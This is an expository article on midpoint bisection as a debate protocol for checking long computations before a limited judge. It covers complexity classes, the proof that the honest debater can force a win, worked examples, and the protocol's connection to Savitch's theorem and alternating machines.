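# Midpoint bisection as a debate protocol for long computations

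## Computations, configurations and debates before a limited judge

Midpoint bisection is a procedure for settling a dispute about a long computation before a judge who cannot run the computation. One debater, Alice, asserts a result, and the other, Bob, disputes it. Alice states the condition of the machine halfway through the run, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, which the judge checks. The procedure belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. AI safety researchers took it up because they expect to need ways to supervise systems that can compute far more than their supervisors can.

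Suppose the computation takes 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and the judge can perform only a few thousand operations. The judge cannot rerun the computation, since that many operations would cover less than one step in a hundred million. A transcript, a written record of every step, does not help much either, because it is as long as the run. A single wrong entry can be enough to change the final result, and checking a few thousand entries at random would almost certainly miss it. The judge therefore needs someone to point to the wrong entry, and a way to tell whether they are doing so honestly without looking at everything else.

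### Configurations and steps

A small machine makes the terms concrete. It has a tape of three cells, each holding 0 or 1, a head that sits on one cell at a time, and an internal state, which is either "carry", "return" or "halted". It is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cut down to almost nothing. It counts upward in binary, starting with 000 on the tape, the head on the rightmost cell and the internal state "carry". It has three rules:

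- In "carry", if the head reads 0, the machine writes 1 and switches to "return".
- In "carry", if the head reads 1, the machine writes 0 and moves the head one cell left. If there is no cell to the left, it halts.
- In "return", the head moves one cell right. If it is already on the rightmost cell, the machine switches to "carry" instead.

One application of a rule is a step. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine at one moment, or, as Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, defines it, all the information needed to describe the machine at that instant. For the counter this means the three cells, the position of the head and the internal state. The run begins like this:

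| Steps taken | Tape | Head on cell | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 3 | carry |
| 1 | 001 | 3 | return |
| 2 | 001 | 3 | carry |
| 3 | 000 | 2 | carry |
| 4 | 010 | 2 | return |
| 5 | 010 | 3 | return |
| 6 | 010 | 3 | carry |

The tape reads 000 at the start and again after three steps. At the start the machine writes a 1 in the third cell, but after three steps it writes a 1 in the second cell. A configuration therefore has to include the head position and the internal state as well as the memory.

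A disputed computation is described by the number of steps it takes, T, and the number of bits needed to write down one configuration, S. The three-cell counter halts after T = 25 steps, and its configurations need S = 7 bits: three for the tape, two for the head position and two for the internal state. With n cells, the same rules give T = 2^(n+2) − n − 4. Each extra cell therefore roughly doubles the running time, but it adds only one bit (occasionally two) to the configuration. With 38 cells, the counter runs for 2^40 − 42 steps. One configuration still fits in 46 bits, or about six bytes, but a transcript of every configuration would fill more than six terabytes.

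It is easy to predict where a counter ends up, but a machine that also does some work at each number can have an answer that is hard to predict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting the primes that can be written with up to n bits. A machine can go through the 2^n numbers in order, test each one and keep a running total. It only has to store the current number, the total and the scratch work for one test, so its configurations stay small even though the run is exponentially long. If Alice and Bob report different totals, the judge has no quick way to tell who is right.

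### How long a machine with short configurations can run

There is a limit to how far T can outgrow S. With S bits one can write at most 2^S different configurations. The machine is deterministic, meaning that each configuration has only one possible successor. So if a configuration ever comes up twice, everything that followed it the first time follows again, including its own reappearance, and the machine goes round forever. The lecture slides MIT's *Space Complexity* put this in one line: "If a configuration repeats, the machine is looping!" A machine that halts therefore never repeats a configuration. A run of T steps passes through T + 1 of them, counting the first and the last, and so

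T + 1 ≤ 2^S.

The slides count the three-cell counter's configurations more tightly by multiplying the numbers of possible head positions, internal states and tape contents. This gives 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 configurations, compared with the 128 that seven bits allow, and the machine takes 25 steps. Many machines with large configurations stop almost at once, far below the bound. The bound also applies only to machines that halt, since a looping machine can run forever in very little memory. Some machines come fairly close to the bound, such as the 38-cell counter, which is within a factor of about 64 of it.

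The difference between the length of a run and the size of a single configuration is useful in a dispute. A run may be exponentially long even though any one configuration takes little effort to write down, send or read.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists measure time and memory against the length n of the input, and treat polynomial growth (n^2, n^3 or any other fixed power) as feasible. P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in a polynomial number of steps. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short witness that a machine can check in a polynomial number of steps. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300, but checking a proposed group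 only requires looking up its 44,850 pairs.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains P, because a machine can use only a polynomial amount of memory in polynomial time. It also contains NP, because a machine can try the possible witnesses one after another and reuse the same memory for each. By the bound above, every problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time.

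Whether PSPACE is larger than P is an open question, and the value of a debate depends on it. If the classes were equal, a polynomial-time judge could solve every problem in PSPACE without debaters. Complexity theorists think this very unlikely. Katz notes that it would also make P equal to NP. In a December 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow described the P versus NP question as unsettled but firmly took the view that the two classes differ. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) reports the first progress in 50 years on the general relationship between time and memory. Ryan Williams of MIT showed how to convert any algorithm into one whose memory is roughly the square root of the original running time. Separating P from PSPACE would require widening that gap between time and memory enormously.

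### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has any reason to let the other's mistake pass.

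Their informal example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of arguments for and against each place, only one line through a very large tree of possible arguments. That line is informative to the extent that both debaters chose the strongest available reply at each turn. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two strong players finish, and that score is evidence about the opening.

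The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. The paper acknowledges that this is an empirical question when the judges are human. To get provable results, it replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, reads the question and the statements, and outputs one bit. The debaters have unlimited computing power. This is a considerable idealisation. The paper lists as concerns that human judges may favour statements that fit their prior beliefs and may lose track of a long exchange, and H does neither. The paper calls its complexity results "analogies only".

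Within the idealised model, each additional statement seems to buy something. With no statements at all the judge works alone and can answer only the questions in P. If Alice may make one statement, she can supply a witness, and the judge can handle NP. If Bob may then reply, the judge can handle questions such as whether the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook has exactly 300 members. Alice names 300 people, and Bob wins if he can name 301. In symbols, Alice can win when

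∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads "there exists a statement x such that for all replies y, the judge, given the question q, accepts". Any fixed number of turns gives one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debates reach all of PSPACE.

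### What it means for a debate to decide a question

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, and let Alice argue for yes and Bob for no. A strategy is a rule that tells a debater what to say after any possible exchange so far. A debate decides a problem under optimal play if two things hold. Whenever the true answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that makes the judge accept, whatever Bob says. Whenever the true answer is no, Bob has a strategy that makes the judge reject, whatever Alice says. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write the condition with one quantifier for each turn. With Alice speaking first and k turns each, it comes to this:

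- If the answer is yes: ∃a₁ ∀b₁ … ∃aₖ ∀bₖ: H(q, a₁, b₁, …, aₖ, bₖ) = 1.
- If the answer is no: ∀a₁ ∃b₁ … ∀aₖ ∃bₖ: H(q, a₁, b₁, …, aₖ, bₖ) = 0.

The second formula is the negation of the first, so for any judge and any question, one of the two debaters can force a win. If the judge always accepts, for instance, that debater is always Alice. The definition requires that, on every input, the debater who can force a win is the one who is right. Designing a debate therefore mostly means designing the judge's rule.

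Irving and colleagues proved that this is possible for every problem in PSPACE, a very large class. For each problem, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the correct answer. Their examples include counting primes, perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps when its state at any moment has a short description. Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, again because memory can be reused. A machine with enough time can work through every possible debate, one after another, in the same polynomial space. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the result as an equality.

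The theorem describes what the debaters can force but doesn't address how much computation they need to do it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, object that in the original model the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. This is not a defect in a theorem about unlimited debaters, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to build debaters.

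There are two ways to show that debates reach all of PSPACE. The 2018 paper's formal proof turns the problem into a quantified Boolean formula, a true-or-false formula whose variables are bound by "there exists" and "for all", and lets Alice and Bob choose the values. The other way is to repeatedly halve the computation itself. The paper describes this in a single sentence, only as an example for simulations in which no step involves chance. Alice gives the result after all the steps and after half of them, and then "Bob says which half interval is a lie, Alice gives the midpoint". They repeat this until they disagree about a single step. A run of 2^40 steps takes forty halvings. If the configurations are as short as those of the 38-cell counter, Alice's forty midpoints total 1,840 bits, which a judge limited to a few thousand operations can read.

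## The rules of the midpoint game and why the honest side wins

The 2018 paper describes halving in one sentence. That conveys the idea, but a judge needs exact rules to pick a winner, starting with what Alice claims before she names any midpoint.

### The opening claim

Every round of the game is about an interval claim, which is a claim that the machine, if it starts in configuration a, is in configuration b exactly t steps later. To turn Alice's answer ("the machine accepts this input") into an interval claim, the debaters need a first configuration, a last configuration and a number of steps.

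Everyone knows the input, so everyone can write down the machine's first configuration. The last configuration is harder, because a machine may accept with scratch work left in its memory, and the judge cannot know in advance what will be there. The lecture notes *14.3. Nondeterministic Space and Savitch's Theorem* solve this by modifying the machine so that, just before it accepts, it writes a blank in every cell, moves the head to the left end of the tape and enters a special accepting state. The modified machine has only one accepting configuration, which everyone can write down before the debate. The notes call this a clearing Turing machine and use it in a theorem about memory, but the same modification works for debates.

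The number of steps T should be a power of two, so that repeated halving ends at exactly one step. A clearing machine that has accepted stays in the accepting configuration forever, so the debaters can round T up to the next power of two, which less than doubles it. For example, the three-cell counter halts after 25 steps with 000 on the tape and the head on the leftmost cell. If it then idles for seven more steps, its run takes 32 steps and a debate about it takes five rounds. From here on, T stands for the rounded number.

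If the machine does not accept, it either stops in some other configuration or runs forever. In both cases it is not in the accepting configuration after T steps, so Alice's claim is false.

When a dispute is about a value, such as a total, rather than a yes or no, Alice can state the whole final configuration as part of her opening claim. The judge checks that it contains her answer, and the machine does not need to clear its memory.

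### The rules

1. The first claim is that the machine gets from its starting configuration to the accepting configuration in T steps. Alice asserts this and Bob disputes it.
2. Suppose the current claim is that the machine gets from a to b in t steps. If t is 1, the debaters stop and the judge applies rule 5. Otherwise Alice names a midpoint m, which she asserts is the machine's configuration t/2 steps after a.
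3. Bob names the half that he considers false. The first half is the claim that the machine gets from a to m in t/2 steps, and the second half is the claim that it gets from m to b in t/2 steps.
4. The half that Bob named becomes the current claim, and the debaters go back to rule 2.
5. The judge runs the machine for one step from a. If the result is b, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

Bob contributes one bit per round by choosing which half to accuse, and he must choose even if he can find nothing wrong with either. He never has to state the correct configuration or explain what is wrong with Alice's, although in some versions both debaters state a midpoint. If Alice is honest, Bob can find nothing wrong in any round, and he loses at the end.

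The current claim is easy to track. If Bob names the first half, m replaces b as the right endpoint, and if he names the second, m replaces a as the left endpoint.

### The proof

Write Mᵗ(a) for the configuration that the machine reaches t steps after a. The machine is deterministic, so there is only one. The current claim is then b = Mᵗ(a). Running the machine for t steps is the same as running it for t/2 steps and then for another t/2:

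Mᵗ(a) = Mᵗᐟ²(Mᵗᐟ²(a)).

Suppose first that Alice names the true midpoint, m = Mᵗᐟ²(a). The first half is then true. The second half states that b = Mᵗᐟ²(m), and since Mᵗᐟ²(m) is the same configuration as Mᵗ(a), this is true if the current claim is true and false if the current claim is false. Now suppose that Alice names any other configuration. The first half is then false, whatever the state of the second. Two things follow:

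- If the current claim is true, Alice can name a midpoint that makes both halves true. Whichever half Bob picks, the next claim is true as well.
- If the current claim is false, every midpoint leaves at least one half false. Bob can pick that half, and the next claim is false as well.

The honest debater can therefore keep a true opening claim true, or a false one false, through every round. A property that each round preserves is called an invariant. After log₂ T rounds the claim covers a single step, and the judge can check it directly. So Alice can force a win if the machine accepts its input, and Bob can if it does not, and the debate therefore decides whether the machine accepts.

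In the argument, an interval claim consists of two shorter claims that must both hold. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the same split to check a transcript in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One subproblem is to check the first half and the other is to check the second, and after log₂ T rounds only individual steps remain.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 proof, Bob finds the false half by running the machine for t/2 steps from each of a and m. He can also use a simpler strategy that needs only the true run. He names the second half if Alice's midpoint matches the true run, and the first half if it doesn't. The left endpoint of the current claim is then always correct and the right endpoint is always wrong. When the endpoints are one step apart, the machine cannot get from the left one to the right one, because a correct configuration always leads to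 another correct configuration.

Alice gains no advantage from not having to write down the whole run at the start. She can decide where to put the false step after Bob names each half, and her midpoints need not belong to any single run that she could have written out. But the proof uses only the current claim and the midpoint she names for it, and if that claim is false, at least one of its halves is false whichever midpoint she names.

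The proof assumes that the honest debater makes no mistakes. The true midpoint is the only one that makes both halves of a true claim true. If Alice is right about the answer but gets one midpoint wrong, the first half becomes false and a competent Bob beats her. Bob can also lose from a winning position by picking a half that is true.

The record of a finished game is not a proof of the answer. If the last step is wrong, the judge knows that Alice asserted something false, but the false claim could be one of her midpoints rather than her answer. If the last step is correct, the judge knows only that Bob's choices did not lead to an error. The verdict's reliability depends on how well the debater on the true side plays.

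### An example with eight steps

Take a machine whose configuration is a single number from 0 to 16. Each step replaces the number x with 3x + 1 mod 17, the remainder when 3x + 1 is divided by 17. The machine starts from 1 and runs for eight steps. The correct result is 15, but Alice claims it is 9.

The rule also works backwards, since each number from 0 to 16 has exactly one predecessor. So exactly one eight-step run ends in 9, and it starts from 7.

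| After step | True run from 1 | Run that ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 16 | 14 |
| 8 | 15 | 9 |

Alice has committed to the 1 at the top of the middle column and the 9 at the bottom of the right-hand column. The two columns differ in every row, so she has to leave the true run at some point. She can choose where, but no legal step will take her from one column to the other.

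In the first game she puts it off as long as possible by naming only true midpoints. She says the number after step four is 2, and Bob chooses the second half, from 2 to 9 in four steps. She then gives 5 as the number after step six, and Bob again chooses the second half. She gives 16 as the number after step seven, and Bob chooses the second half once more, which leaves the claim that one step leads from 16 to 9. The judge works out that 3 × 16 + 1 = 49, which leaves a remainder of 15, not 9, so Bob wins.

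In the second game Alice switches from true numbers to false ones earlier. She again gives 2 after step four, and Bob names the second half. She then gives 10 after step six. The machine does get from 10 to 9 in two steps, through 14, so the error is no longer at the end of the run, as it was in the first game. It is now in steps five and six, because two steps from 2 lead to 5, not 10. Bob therefore has to name the first half. If he names the second out of habit, Alice says 14 and wins.

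After Bob names the first half, Alice has to give the number after step five. If she says 7, which is correct, the step from 7 to 10 is wrong, because 7 leads to 5. If she says 3, the step from 3 to 10 is correct, but the step from 2 to 3 is wrong, because 2 leads to 7. Any other number makes both steps wrong. In each case, Bob names a wrong step and wins again.

Suppose the judge did without Bob and picked each half by tossing a coin. In the first game, where only one of the eight steps is wrong, the judge would catch Alice one time in eight. In a run of 2^40 steps with one wrong step, the judge would catch her about one time in a trillion.

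### Slips in the published rules

The protocol printed in the 2023 preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues differs from the rules above in ways that matter to anyone who implements it. In the preprint, Bob outputs a bit in each round. Under rule (b), the bit is 1 if Alice is lying about the first half and 0 if she is lying about the second. Under rule (c), however, the debaters move to the second half after a 1 and the first half after a 0, so they always end up in the half that Bob did not accuse.

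If Bob followed these rules in the first game above, he would lose. Alice says 2, Bob correctly accuses the second half, and the game continues in the first half, where the machine does get from 1 to 2 in four steps. Alice can then tell the truth until the end and win with a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the rule unchanged in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024.

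This looks like a slip of notation, not a flaw in the result. Swapping 0 and 1 in either rule fixes it, and the paper's proof only makes sense with that fix. The paper's description of the protocol in words, where Bob chooses which half to continue in, is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also state the procedure correctly in a footnote to their 2026 paper: the challenger points to the half they claim is wrong, and the path is repeatedly halved until only adjacent states remain.

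The judge's final check also needs a correction. In both printed versions, the judge checks that the last two configurations Alice output form one valid step, but the judge should check the endpoints of the last interval. In the first game, Alice's last two midpoints were 5 and 16, which form a valid step, so a judge following the printed rule literally would declare her the winner. The endpoints of the last interval were 16 and 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues repeat the wording in their conference slides, which present the protocol as a warm-up for later ones. The printed rules also never define the end of the first interval, which should be the single accepting configuration.

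### How many rounds and how many bits

A debate about a T-step computation takes log₂ T rounds. In each round, Alice names one configuration of S bits and Bob replies with one bit, so the midpoints total S log₂ T bits.

A debate over a run of 2^40 steps with 1,000-bit configurations takes 40 rounds. The midpoints total 40,000 bits, or 5,000 bytes, which is about two pages of text. Bob's replies add 40 bits. A transcript of every configuration would take about 137 terabytes. Doubling the length of the run would double the transcript but add only one round and 1,001 bits to the debate.

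A judge who can perform only a few thousand operations could not read all 40,000 bits, but doesn't need to in order to reach a verdict. Bob's 40 bits determine which two configurations are the endpoints of the last interval, and those two total 2,000 bits. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the judge also checks that every midpoint is a valid configuration, which takes time proportional to S log₂ T.

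That check is convenient but not necessary. If Alice names a string that does not describe a configuration, the machine can never reach it, so the first half is false and Bob can win by choosing that half. The judge does need to enforce the limit of S bits, since otherwise Alice could name midpoints too long for anyone to read.

If the judge can run the machine for 1,024 steps, the debaters can stop when the disputed interval is that long, after 30 rounds, instead of narrowing it to a single step in 40. The proof stays the same except that the judge's last check is longer.

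Having an opponent seems to reduce the judge's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocol with interactive proofs in which a single untrusted prover must convince the judge, with no opponent. The best such method they knew of in 2023 takes the judge time proportional to S² times a power of log T, and it was an open question whether S² could be reduced to S. They also describe that method as quite complex, whereas the midpoint game has five rules.

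A machine that halts takes fewer than 2^S steps, so the debaters can set T = 2^S when nobody knows how long the run takes. The debate then takes S rounds and S² bits of midpoints. With 1,000-bit configurations, that is at most 1,000 rounds and a million bits (125 kilobytes), even for a run of 2^1000 steps.

For any problem in PSPACE, S is polynomial in the length of the input, and so is S². A polynomial-time judge can therefore follow the whole debate. This proves that debates can decide every problem in PSPACE without first turning it into a quantified Boolean formula.

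### Counting primes

The 2018 paper also turns its prime-counting example into a halving game, in which Alice and Bob disagree about how many primes are below a large number x. The primes can be counted without testing each number. Irving and colleagues cited a method that takes roughly √x steps, and the best methods in *A Note on Algorithms for Computing $p_n$* (2025) still take about that long. For x = 2^200, this is about 10^30 steps.

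In the debate, Alice states the number of primes below x and the number below x/2. The judge subtracts to get her implied count for the range from x/2 to x. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, because two correct counts would add up to a correct total. Bob says which half is wrong. Alice then states how many primes are in the lower half of that range, the judge gets the count for the upper half by subtraction, and they continue until the range contains a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime.

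With x = 16 this takes four rounds. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She says four of them are below 8, which is true and leaves three between 8 and 15, where there are really two. Bob names the upper range. She says one is between 8 and 11, which leaves two between 12 and 15, and Bob names the upper range again. She says there is one at 12 or 13, which leaves one at 14 or 15. Finally she says 14 is not prime, so she must claim that 15 is. Bob points to 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

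For x = 2^200, the debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge does 200 subtractions and one primality test. Alice's best strategy is to state the correct total at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

As before, the proof is that a false total always leaves a false part, but in the midpoint game the second half starts from whatever configuration Alice has named. When she said 10 in the example, the question about the last two steps became a question about where 10 leads. In the prime count, no configuration passes from one half to the other, so the number of primes between 8 and 15 is the same whatever Alice says about the numbers below 8.

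Alice and the judge could also play the midpoint game on this problem, using the machine that tests the numbers one by one, but Alice would then have to name one of that machine's full configurations in each round. In the counting version she states only a count, which for x = 2^200 has at most 200 bits. The counting version also stops at a whole primality test instead of a single machine step, because the judge can do the test without help. Both advantages depend on the answer being a sum of parts that do not affect one another. The 3x + 1 example lacks this property, because the result of the last four steps depends on the number after step four.

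## The same recursion in Savitch's theorem

Walter Savitch halved computations in this way in the late 1960s, long before anyone proposed debate, to answer a question about memory. He was then a graduate student of Stephen Cook, and the result was his thesis, according to Richard Lipton's *Savitch's Theorem* (2009). He published it in 1970. The theorem concerns nondeterministic machines, which may have several possible next steps where an ordinary machine has one. Whatever such a machine can solve with S bits of memory, a deterministic machine can solve with about S² bits. In symbols,

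NSPACE(S) ⊆ DSPACE(S²),

where NSPACE(S) is the class of problems that nondeterministic machines can solve with memory proportional to S, and DSPACE(S²) is the class that deterministic machines can solve with memory proportional to S². The theorem holds whenever S is at least log n for inputs of length n, which is enough memory to record a position in the input.

### Nondeterminism as reachability

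A nondeterministic machine accepts its input if at least one sequence of choices leads to the accepting configuration, even if all the others fail. The definition does not require a way to find that sequence. Such machines are a mathematical device, and the University of Massachusetts lecture slides *Alternation* describe them as fictitious and probably impossible to build.

One can picture the machine as a graph, with a point for every configuration and an arrow for every possible step. If the machine is deterministic, at most one arrow leaves each point, so there is a single path to follow from the start. If it is nondeterministic, the paths branch, and the machine accepts when some path leads from the starting configuration to the accepting one. (The clearing modification from the last section works here too, so there is only one accepting configuration.)

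The graph has at most 2^S points. If a path visits a point twice, cutting out the loop leaves a shorter path with the same ends. So if an accepting path exists, there is one with fewer than 2^S steps. If the machine idles once it has accepted, that path can be extended to exactly 2^S steps, so the debaters can take T = 2^S.

For example, suppose a machine's configuration is a number from 0 to 7, so that S = 3. In each step it either adds 2 or doubles the number, then keeps the remainder after division by 8. It can get from 1 to 6 in eight steps in more than one way. One path is 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, 3, 5, 7, 6, which doubles only at the end, and another is 1, 3, 5, 7, 6, 0, 2, 4, 6. It cannot get from 2 to 7 in any number of steps, because adding 2 and doubling both keep an even number even.

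### The procedure REACH

Savitch's procedure answers the question "can the machine get from a to b in exactly 2^i steps?" by asking the same question about half the distance:

```
REACH(a, b, i)
1   if i = 0: answer yes if a single step leads from a to b, otherwise no
2   for every string m of S bits:
3       if REACH(a, m, i − 1) answers yes,
4       and REACH(m, b, i − 1), run in the same memory, also answers yes:
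5           answer yes
6   answer no
```

To find out whether a machine accepts, one calls REACH with the starting configuration, the accepting configuration and i = S. The midpoint is not known in advance, so line 2 tries every string of the right length, including configurations that the machine never visits. Published versions often test for at most 2^i steps instead of exactly 2^i, in which case line 1 must also return yes when a and b are the same.

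While a call is waiting for one of its two subcalls, it has to remember the midpoint it is trying, which takes S bits, and whether it is at line 3 or line 4, which takes one more. It does not need its own copy of a and b, because each of them is either an endpoint or the midpoint of the call above. If M(i) is the memory for a call at level i, ignoring the small amount of working room for line 1, then

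M(i) = M(i − 1) + S + 1, and therefore M(S) = S(S + 1).

This is where the square comes from: there are S levels, and each stores one configuration.

The procedure saves memory because the call on line 4 reuses the space used by the call on line 3. Once the first call has finished, only its yes-or-no answer is needed, so the second call can overwrite everything the first one wrote. If the two calls had separate memory, the recurrence would be M(i) = 2M(i − 1) + S + 1. The total would roughly double at each level and reach (2^S − 1)(S + 1) bits, which is about the size of a transcript of the whole run.

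Time does not allow the same trick, because a machine cannot reuse a step it has already spent. Line 2 goes through 2^S midpoints and makes up to two calls for each, so every level multiplies the number of single-step checks by up to 2^(S+1):

C(i) ≤ 2^(S+1) × C(i − 1), and therefore C(S) ≤ 2^(S(S+1)).

The running time is on the order of 2^(S²), whereas a path through the graph needs at most 2^S steps.

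The same procedure works on any directed graph. For a graph with n points, S is log₂ n, and *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (2026) gives bounds of O(log² n) memory and n^O(log n) time. With about a million points (2^20), REACH needs roughly 420 bits, while an ordinary search that marks each visited point needs at least one bit per point, or more than a million bits. But the ordinary search finishes in time proportional to the size of the graph, while REACH may make as many as 2^420 checks (about 10^126), too many for practical tasks such as finding a route on a map.

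### Reading the procedure as a game

Line 5 needs only one midpoint that works, and the procedure loops over all of them because nothing tells it which one. A debater who knows a path can simply name a midpoint on it. Lines 3 and 4 have to check both halves, but if one of them is false, an opponent who knows which can name it and leave the other alone. With those two changes, the procedure becomes the midpoint game:

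| REACH | Midpoint game |
|---|---|
| The inputs a, b and i | The current claim, that the machine can get from a to b in 2^i steps |
| Line 2 tries every m | Alice names one m |
| Lines 3 and 4 check both halves | Bob names one half |
| Line 1 checks a single step | The judge checks a single step |
| The answer is yes | Alice can force a win |
| The answer is no | Bob can force a win |

The last two rows follow from the invariant in the previous section, applied one level at a time.

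When REACH gets down to a single step, its memory holds one midpoint and one bit for each level, just as a debate that has reached a single step consists of one midpoint and one bit for each round. At any moment, then, the memory of Savitch's procedure holds the record of one debate, possibly unfinished. The procedure goes through these records one at a time, overwriting each with the next.

A complete debate is S(S + 1) bits long, so there are 2^(S(S+1)) possible debates. For the machine with eight numbers, that is 12 bits and 4,096 debates. REACH does not have to visit them all, because it skips the second half when the first fails and stops at the first midpoint that works. To reject the claim that the machine can get from 2 to 7 in eight steps, REACH makes 801 single-step checks, trying midpoints in order from 0 to 7. A debate about the same claim takes three rounds, and the judge checks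 one step.

The number of possible debates grows much faster than the length of a single debate. With S = 4, a debate takes 20 bits, so there are about a million possible debates. With S = 10, it takes 110 bits, so there are about 10^33. The judge avoids searching through them only because the debaters know which branch to follow, and they may have to do a lot of work to find it.

For a deterministic machine, there is no reason to run REACH, because one can run the machine itself from the start, using S bits of memory and T steps. Halving is still useful in a debate about a deterministic machine, because the judge does not have time for T steps.

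### Claiming that a path exists, and claiming that none does

When the disputed machine is nondeterministic, the debaters' tasks change, but the rules of the game stay almost the same. Alice now claims that the machine can get from a to b in t steps, and at the end the judge checks whether any permitted step leads from the left endpoint to the right one.

Alice has more freedom than before. For the claim that the small machine gets from 1 to 6 in eight steps, five of the eight possible midpoints (0, 1, 2, 4 and 6) lie on a suitable path, and she can win from any of them. She also does not have to keep to a path she chose earlier, because after Bob names a half, she can use any path between its endpoints.

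Bob has a harder job. In a deterministic dispute he could compare Alice's midpoint with the one true run. Here he claims that no path exists, so whichever midpoint Alice names, he has to find a half that no path crosses. He can do this if he knows, for each moment, the set of configurations the machine could have reached by then from the start. He picks the second half if Alice's midpoint is in the set for its moment, and the first half otherwise. The left endpoint is then always reachable at its moment and the right endpoint never is, so when they are one step apart, no step connects them. However, the set can contain exponentially many configurations.

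Sometimes Bob needs much less. When Alice claims that the small machine gets from 2 to 7, Bob can choose the second half whenever her midpoint is even and the first half whenever it is odd. The left endpoint then stays even and the right endpoint stays odd, and no step leads from an even number to an odd one. More generally, Bob can win using any property that the starting configuration has, the accepting configuration lacks, and every step preserves, if he can tell whether a given midpoint has it.

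The debaters could swap roles. In 1988 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that nondeterministic space is closed under complement, which *Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (Koucký, Mertz and colleagues, 2025) states as coNSPACE(O(S)) ⊆ NSPACE(O(S)). If one nondeterministic machine can recognise with S bits of memory that a path exists, another can recognise with memory proportional to S that no path exists. Bob's denial is therefore equivalent to claiming that the second machine's graph has an accepting path. Bob could name midpoints on that path, and Alice could choose halves.

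### Why debates cannot go beyond PSPACE

If S is polynomial in the length of the input, so is S². Deterministic machines with polynomial memory can therefore solve the same problems as nondeterministic ones, or PSPACE = NPSPACE. Debates about nondeterministic machines with polynomial memory stay within PSPACE for the same reason.

No cleverer kind of debate gets any further, as long as it has polynomially many bits and a judge who runs in polynomial time. To see this, take any such debate, with or without midpoints, and suppose a deterministic machine has to work out whether Alice can force a win. It can apply three rules:

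- If the exchange is complete, run the judge. Alice wins if the judge accepts.
- If the next bit is Alice's, she can force a win if at least one of 0 and 1 leads to an exchange from which she can.
- If the next bit is Bob's, she can force a win only if both 0 and 1 lead to such an exchange.

The machine works depth first. It writes a 0 for the next bit and evaluates the resulting exchange. If the player choosing that bit does not win with 0, the machine replaces it with a 1 and evaluates again in the same memory. It does not need to store the earlier result separately, because it writes a 1 in one of Alice's or Bob's positions only after 0 has failed for that player. For a debate of p bits, the machine needs p bits for the current exchange plus whatever memory the judge uses. It may have to run the judge 2^p times, but PSPACE puts no limit on time.

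This argument holds even if the debaters have unlimited computing power, because the machine examines every reply they could give. Debates can therefore decide only problems in PSPACE, and by the midpoint game they can decide all of them.

### Alternating machines

These two facts long predate the proposal to use debate for AI safety. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved general versions of both in *Alternation* (1981), and together these give Savitch's theorem. The paper defines alternating machines, which have two main kinds of state. From an existential state, the machine accepts if at least one possible next configuration leads to acceptance. From a universal state, it accepts only if all of them do. A nondeterministic machine is an alternating machine with no universal states.

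Chandra and colleagues mostly describe alternation as parallel computing, in which a process starts one new process for each possible next configuration and combines their answers with "or" or "and". It can equally be read as a debate in which Alice chooses the next step in existential states and Bob chooses it in universal ones. An alternating machine's running time is the length of a single branch of the computation tree, not the size of the tree, so it corresponds to the length of one debate, including the judge's work at the end.

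Their first theorem is that NSPACE(S) lies within alternating time proportional to S². The machine writes down a middle configuration using existential choices, which takes about S steps, and then makes a universal choice between the two halves. Since only one branch counts towards the time, the second half adds nothing. The Massachusetts slides give the recurrence as

T(d) = O(S) + T(d − 1),

where d is the number of halvings left and T(d) is the time they take. There are about S halvings, so the total is of the order of S². This is the midpoint game, with Alice and Bob replaced by two kinds of state.

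The second theorem is that a deterministic machine can evaluate any alternating computation of time T with memory proportional to T. The machine uses the depth-first evaluation above, but storing a whole branch might take T² bits, because a branch of T steps can pass through T configurations of up to about T bits each. Chandra and colleagues therefore store only the current configuration and the list of at most T choices that led to it. To back up, the machine can start again from the beginning and repeat all but the last choice.

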